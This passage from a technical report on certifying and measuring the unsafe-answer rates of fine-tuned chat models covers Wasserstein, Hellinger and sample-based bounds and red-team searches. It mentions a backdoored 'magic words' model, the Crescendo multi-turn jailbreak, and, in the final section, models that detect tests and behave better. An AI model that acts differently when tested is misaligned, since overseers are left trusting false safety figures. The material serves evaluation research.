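Robust training may still lower the true worst case, even without a proof that it does. In the experiment with sentiment data, the mixture with 10% harmful examples lies within 0.2 of the clean data in $W_1$, for embeddings of length 1. A certificate of that radius must therefore allow a rate of at least 32.9% for the ordinary model and at least 20.0% for the one trained with Vulnerability-Aware Alignment. Most of this difference was already there without harmful data, when the rates were 23.1% and 12.4%, but the robust model's rate also rose slightly less when harmful data were added.

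The certified limit can be no lower than these figures, which come from one kind of harmful data. The large gap between BeaverTails and LLM-LAT in the *Panacea* experiments suggests that a different kind might erase the defence's advantage. Still, a defence that helps on four tasks and two models probably also lowers the unsafe rate on many untested data sets.

Robust training also combines well with certification. Sinha and colleagues trained their digit classifier against moved images, then computed limits for the finished network. Similarly, a provider could safety-train a chat model robustly, grow a certified box around the weights of its last layer, and keep later updates inside the box. The proof would not depend on whether training had found the true worst case. If robust training made the model less sensitive in the directions that matter for safety, the same limit on the unsafe rate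 could allow a larger box, leaving customers more room to fine-tune. None of the groups in this section tried this, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

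## Measuring how loose a certificate is

A certified limit of 25% may mean that some nearby prompt distribution pushes the model to a 25% unsafe rate, or that the model never exceeds 3% and the other 22 percentage points come from looseness in the proof. To find out which, the company can search the certified set for the distribution with the highest unsafe rate. The slack is the certified limit minus the highest unsafe rate found in that set so far.

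### Searching the certified set

For the prompt claim, the company could proceed in four steps:

1. Fix the judge, the ground metric and several radii, and compute the certified limit at each radius.
2. Search each ball for a bad distribution. Attackers reword the test prompts, and the company records how far each prompt is from the closest version that got an unsafe answer. It then spends the transport budget on the cheapest moves first.
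3. Run the worst distribution found through the model again and keep only the new result, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.
4. Subtract that rate from the limit at the same radius, and publish the slack together with the limit and a description of the search.

Part of the slack allows for sampling error. With 330 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality adds 6.7 points to every limit. The company should list those points separately, because more test prompts would remove most of them.

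The data claim takes much more compute to search, because each candidate is a data set that needs its own fine-tuning run and test. A search of a few dozen runs could include mixtures with several kinds of harmful data, harmless examples that gradient methods rank as risky, and partly poisoned sets like the number lists. If the certificate averages over random seeds, the search should too, or it would pick out unlucky seeds.

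For the weight claim, the attacker can change the weights directly. Each step moves the weights in the direction that raises the unsafe rate, then moves them back into the certified region if they have left it.

A search can also expose errors, because a rate above the certified limit means that either an assumption is false or someone has made a mistake. Finding no such rate is weak evidence that the certificate is correct when the slack is large. If the correct limit is 30 points above the highest rate the search finds, a mistake could lower the certified limit by 30 points and the search would not detect it.

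### Loose proof, over-wide set or weak search

Let $c$ be the certified limit and $w$ the true highest unsafe rate in the ball. Let $r$ be the highest rate among those distributions in the ball that could occur in practice, and $f$ the highest rate found. If the search uses only realistic prompts, the slack splits into three parts:

$$c-f=\underbrace{(c-w)}_{\text{loose proof}}+\underbrace{(w-r)}_{\text{over-wide set}}+\underbrace{(r-f)}_{\text{weak search}}.$$

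The company observes only $c$ and $f$. The earlier example shows how the parts can differ. In it, 1% of prompts get an unsafe answer, 5% lie at a distance of 0.1 from the unsafe set, and 94% lie at 0.5. Suppose the unsafe neighbours at 0.5 are points in embedding space that match no text, and a red team finds unsafe rewordings for three fifths of the prompts at 0.1, each at a distance of 0.2 from the original prompt. The certified limit is the Lipschitz bound with $L=10$.

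| Radius in $W_1$ | Certified limit | True worst case | Worst case among real texts | Found | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 3.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0.02 | 21% | 9% | 6% | 4% | 17 points |
| 0.05 | 51% | 15% | 6% | 4% | 47 points |
| 0.1 | 100% | 25% | 6% | 4% | 96 points |

At the smallest radius, 0.005, the weak search accounts for all the slack, so a company that measured slack only there would conclude that its proof was nearly perfect. But at a radius of 0.1, the proof accounts for 75 points of slack, the over-wide set for 19 and the search for 2.

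With a real model the middle columns are unknown, but they can be estimated roughly by changing one ingredient at a time. One can test the proof by keeping the set fixed and computing a second valid limit by another method. If the second limit is lower, the first proof was loose by at least the difference. On very small models an exact calculation may be possible. Sosnin and colleagues did this and found that their fast limits on the trained weights were 22 times too wide.

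The company can test the set by removing members that could never occur and recomputing the limit with the same method. For example, it could restrict the worst-case search to a long list of real prompts. It can also check whether any group of users could produce the worst distribution that the calculation returns.

The search is harder to judge. If the unsafe rate it finds keeps rising with more effort, the search is incomplete, but it may be incomplete even if the rate levels off, because the attackers may all be missing the same flaw. A better test is to run the search on a model with a planted flaw, such as the "magic words" model of Qi and colleagues. Someone who knows the words can raise that model's unsafe rate to 63.3%, so a search that returns 10% is missing most of what it should find.

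Small slack does not make a certificate useful. In the *Panacea* experiment, a sound data certificate of radius 0.1 around the training set with 5% BeaverTails examples must allow at least 74.6%, so even a vacuous limit of 100% would have at most 25.4 points of slack. The limit there is high mostly because of the model, and a better proof could do little to lower it.

### Hellinger against Wasserstein

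The best-known experimental comparison dates from 2022. Weber and colleagues set their Hellinger certificate against two Wasserstein certificates. For yes-or-no outcomes, with a reference rate $R$ and a Hellinger distance of at most $\rho$, their limit is

$$R+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{R(1-R)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2R),$$

which holds as long as $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt R$. A rate of 1% becomes 5.7% at a distance of 0.1 and 25% at 0.3, and the limit reaches 100% at about 0.95. The formula contains nothing about the model except its unsafe rate, so it works as well for a huge network as for a tiny one.

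This proof adds no looseness when $R$ is known exactly. If unsafe prompts become 5.7 times as common as in the reference distribution, and safe ones are reduced to match, the Hellinger distance from the reference is exactly 0.1 and the unsafe rate is 5.7%, which equals the bound. Any looseness in practice must therefore come from sampling error, the set or the search.

The comparison used artificial data drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. Every point was shifted by the same vector, so each shift could be measured in both Hellinger and Wasserstein distance. The models were small fully connected networks of varying width and depth. One rival certificate used the network's Lipschitz constant, and the other was the method of Sinha and colleagues, which soon became vacuous as the shift grew. Both rivals loosened as the networks got larger, while the Hellinger limit hardly changed.

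The artificial data suit the Hellinger distance because normal distributions overlap even after a shift. Moving a single bell curve by 0.28 standard deviations gives a Hellinger distance of 0.1, and moving it by 0.87 gives 0.3. Two distributions that share no examples are at the maximum distance of 1, however similar their texts, and then the only possible limit is 100%. If some prompts are new and the rest keep their relative frequencies, the distance is 0.1 when 2% are new and 0.3 when 17% are. The company's two sets of dialogues share no texts, so a Hellinger ball around last quarter's data would never contain this quarter's.

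A defender could say that the prompt claim is about the sources of the prompts rather than the samples. If two samples of customer messages come from the same source, the distance between their sources is zero, even if the samples have no messages in common. But the company would have to know that distance, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from data as largely an open problem.

The comparison also doesn't separate the looseness of the proofs from differences in the sets they cover. At the same shift, a Wasserstein ball and a Hellinger ball contain different distributions, and the Wasserstein ball includes ones in which an adversary moves each example in the most damaging direction. The Wasserstein limits are higher partly because they cover these distributions. How much this contributes is unclear, but the limits grew with network size while the balls stayed the same, which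 suggests that loose proofs also contribute.

Another experiment by the same group shows how much the measured slack depends on the search. They generated 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in a set of photographs and a set of reviews, and the error rates stayed well below the certified limit. They explained the gap by noting that random changes may miss the worst case and that the ball also contains shifts other than changes in the class mix.

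In the other experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour revealed the right answer, trained a classifier on them, and then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. The classifier had learned to rely on colour, so it failed on the swapped digits. The certificate used the same formula as before but was now quite tight, because this shift happened to be the most damaging one in the ball. If a classifier makes no errors on the original digits and misclassifies every swapped one, its error rate on a mixture with a share $s$ of swapped digits is $s$, and the Hellinger limit at that distance is also exactly $s$.

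### A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$

Certificates that multiply a radius by a Lipschitz constant need a proved value of that constant, usually found by bounding each layer and combining the results. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the combined bound small by limiting the weights throughout training. Their largest models had 145 million parameters, which is very small by the standards of current chat models.

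A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same size. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the limits on the weights until the bound reached $10^{264}$. If an unsafe rate had a constant of that size, the radius would have to be below $10^{-266}$ to keep the certified increase under one percentage point.

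Most of this number probably comes from multiplying the layers' bounds together. Suppose one layer stretches its input tenfold in one direction and shrinks it tenfold in another, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so multiplying gives 100. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is accurate only when the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most, and with many layers the error compounds.

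Measurements of the trained model also suggest that the bound is loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation inside the model with the bound of $10^{264}$ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model works far from the worst case, which is reasonable for ordinary text, but small activations do not prove a small slope. To measure the slack, one would search for two nearby inputs with very different outputs, because the steepest such pair gives a lower bound on the true constant.

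Smaller experiments gave better results. On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. On small photographs, two simple networks classified about 45% of the images correctly, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound stayed more accurate under strong attacks, so enforcing a bound can improve real robustness even if the bound is loose.

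The data claim has the same problem, because its constant $K$ contains $L_\theta$, and a bound on the effect of an early layer's weights contains the bounds on every later layer.

### A certificate for whole conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) reports both certified and measured safety for six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. Its certificate is a prompt claim, an upper bound on the chance that a conversation of a given length ever becomes unsafe when an attacker may change up to five characters in each user message and sees every reply before writing the next message.

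Measured safety exceeded certified safety by 0.18 to 0.30 (one passage gives the smallest gap as 0.19). These gaps don't measure slack as defined here, because they come from an attack outside the certified set. The attack, Crescendo, leads the model step by step from innocent questions to harmful ones and changes far more than five characters, so its success could neither confirm nor refute the certificate. The paper also reports results for a simpler attack that stays inside the set. Against that attack, the slack is larger, at 0.28 to 0.42.

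The same test, repeated at three radii on the old Llama-2-7B-Chat model, is a rare published example of the procedure described above. The table converts the reported safety figures into unsafe rates.

| Characters changed per message | Limit, 5 turns | Found, 5 turns | Slack | Limit, 10 turns | Found, 10 turns | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 25% | 26 points | 81% | 42% | 39 points |
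| 5 | 64% | 34% | 30 points | 87% | 51% | 36 points |
| 7 | 76% | 45% | 31 points | 93% | 63% | 30 points |

For ten turns, the slack shrinks as the radius grows because the certificate's limit is nearing 100% and can rise only a little further, while the attack's success rate can still rise a lot. The shrinking slack doesn't mean the certificate is getting better, but readers couldn't tell this from the slack figures without the limits.

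Some of the slack comes from the proof. The simplest valid method raises the worst single-turn chance of staying safe to the power of the number of turns, which gives a limit of 71% for five turns at the middle radius. The improved method groups conversation states into clusters and certifies movement within and between clusters separately. Its limit is 64% with four clusters, 61% with two and 75% with eight. The set is the same each time, so at least 14 points of the eight-cluster limit is slack from the proof.

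The search probably contributes too, because the certificate covers attackers who adapt to each reply and the simpler attack does not adapt. Replacing the default judge, which looks for refusals and unsafe keywords, with a neural classifier also widened the slack at five turns from 30 to 37 points. A rate measured in 100 independent trials is uncertain by up to about 10 points either way, twice the figure in the paper.

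A more serious concern is that these limits may not be proved. The theorems require the worst case over every safe state of the conversation, but Liu, Chong and colleagues estimated the relevant quantities from 100 samples per cluster. They built the clusters from safe conversations and acknowledge that these may not cover the states an attacker can reach. The limits might therefore be too low in places, and a slack of 30 points would hide this.

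### Testing the new model instead

Once the fine-tuned model exists, the company can simply test it. If the true unsafe rate were $u$, the chance of seeing no unsafe answer in $n$ independent prompts would be $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the limit is 0.3%. Statisticians call the general version, which allows for any number of failures, the Clopper–Pearson limit. It finds the highest rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 5% of the time. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use it to certify systems that act only when they are confident enough. It is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when failures are rare:

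| Prompts | Unsafe answers | 95% limit from Hoeffding | Exact 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 7 | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| 330 | 0 | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The first row is our company's test from last quarter. Its limit falls from 9% to 4% with no new data because the exact calculation uses the fact that every outcome is a yes or a no. A Wasserstein certificate whose worst-case scores take values between 0 and 1 can't use this formula directly, though other bounds are tighter when the variance is low.

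None of the Wasserstein or weight-region certificates described so far comes near 0.3% for a chat model after fine-tuning. If each of a provider's 1,000 models passes 1,000 prompts without a failure, the limit for each model rises only to 1.0%, and all 1,000 limits hold together with 95% confidence.

Certification takes many more examples when the true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate how many examples it takes to certify an error rate of at most 10% with an 80% chance of success. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 examples, and fifty groups certified jointly need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. A provider that promises an error rate of at most 5% should therefore aim for models with rates well below 5%, or many acceptable models will fail their tests by chance.

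Guarantees from samples can also have very little slack. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, computed such limits for Llama-3.1 models under attack and reported that they were generally close to the measured risk. Their system checks each statement as the model writes it and rewrites any that a guardrail model flags. The same kind of guardrail model defines the risk, so harm it fails to recognise would be missing from both the measured risk and the limit.

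Such limits are tight because they cover only one model on one prompt distribution, which leaves sampling error as the only source of looseness. The 0.3% does not cover reworded prompts, a different judge or next quarter's fine-tuning run. A larger sample of the standard prompts would not have exposed the "magic words" model. The limit also requires fresh prompts, not ones the company used to choose between training runs.

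### Sample-based guarantees when the data shift

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested whether a limit measured on one distribution roughly holds on a nearby one. The test used conformal risk control, a method that sets a confidence threshold from labelled examples. The system answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, and the method guarantees that the error rate among those answers stays below a target. The tasks were extracting names, answering factual questions, classifying text and producing structured data, so the errors were wrong answers rather than unsafe ones.

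The guarantee held when the new data came from the same source. Out of 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51, a bound that uses the variance certified 72, and a newer betting-based method certified 80. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its target on test data. All three methods used the same data and targets, so the difference between 51 and 80 is another direct measure of how loose a proof is.

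Kotte then set thresholds on one data set and applied them to another. The target of 10% failed in 14 of 16 transfers. These were harsh tests, because without a threshold the models erred on at least 40% of the new examples. If a fraction $\mu$ of all answers are wrong and the target is $\alpha$, any method that guarantees the target has to withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers. With $\mu=40\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, that is a third of them.

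A milder test split two data sets by document order to imitate drift over time. The fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases. Adjusting the threshold after every observed error reduced this to 1 of 25, but did not fix the failures on the harsher transfers at any of the seven adjustment speeds tried. A monitor met the target in all 16 transfers only when it also received feedback on whether the withheld answers would have been right. A company could imitate this by having its judge mark every answer, including blocked ones, though the judge would need to be reliable on the shifted data too.

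Fine-tuning causes a shift that is especially hard to correct. If the mix of prompts changes but the model doesn't, one can give more weight to the test prompts that have become more common. Priye and colleagues did this for a system that routes users' messages. When 30% of the messages fell outside the subjects it knew, its accuracy on the messages it acted on fell to 75.3%, against a usual target of 90%. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of messages.

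After fine-tuning, the outcomes may change while the prompts stay the same, so reweighting the prompts can't correct for the shift. In a simulation of this case, Priye and colleagues restored 91.3% precision with fresh labels, but the system handled about half as many messages, and it stopped acting under a shift twice as severe. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of a small shift with 2,000 probes.

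How much it costs not to know the shift appears most clearly in Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*. They required a system to answer at least a set share of shifted traffic and to keep its error rate below a target. They assumed that only the mix of inputs changes and that no input becomes more than a fixed number of times as common, which rules out both fine-tuning and entirely new texts. Across 1,024 artificial settings, they compared several methods:

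| Method | Settings certified | Settings with clear violations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the shift | 583 | 0 |
| Shift estimated from data | 8 | 0 |
| Distributionally robust baseline (not Wasserstein) | 0 | not applicable |
| Three methods without a joint guarantee | not applicable | 108, 40 and 662 |

The distributionally robust baseline made no false promises because it certified nothing. Estimating the shift instead of knowing it reduced the number of certified settings from 583 to 8. Liu, Qiao and colleagues also tested a real shift, from questions about encyclopaedia articles to questions about news, and their method certified nothing. Withholding a certificate at least avoids false assurance, and the operator must then collect more data, improve the model or accept a weaker promise.

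### When the model recognises the test

Every figure in this section, whether certified, searched for or re-tested, starts from a measurement of how a model behaves in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

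A certificate can be wrong if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better, because every measured rate of unsafe answers is then too low. Suppose the company's model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests from real users but to only 2% of those in the test. A certificate that starts from 2% and adds 2 points for a small radius has a limit of 4%, but the real rate is already 5% at the reference. More test prompts would narrow the margin of error around the 2% without correcting it.

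The slack doesn't reveal this either. A search that uses obvious test prompts finds too few unsafe answers, which makes the slack look larger and the certificate more cautious than it is. In principle the prompt claim could cover the difference, since real requests and test requests are two prompt distributions. But if the two are close in the chosen metric and the model treats them differently, $L$ is large and so is any valid limit. The company can check for the problem by rewriting harmful requests from its own logs, mixing them into ordinary traffic, and comparing the unsafe rate with the one from the standard test.
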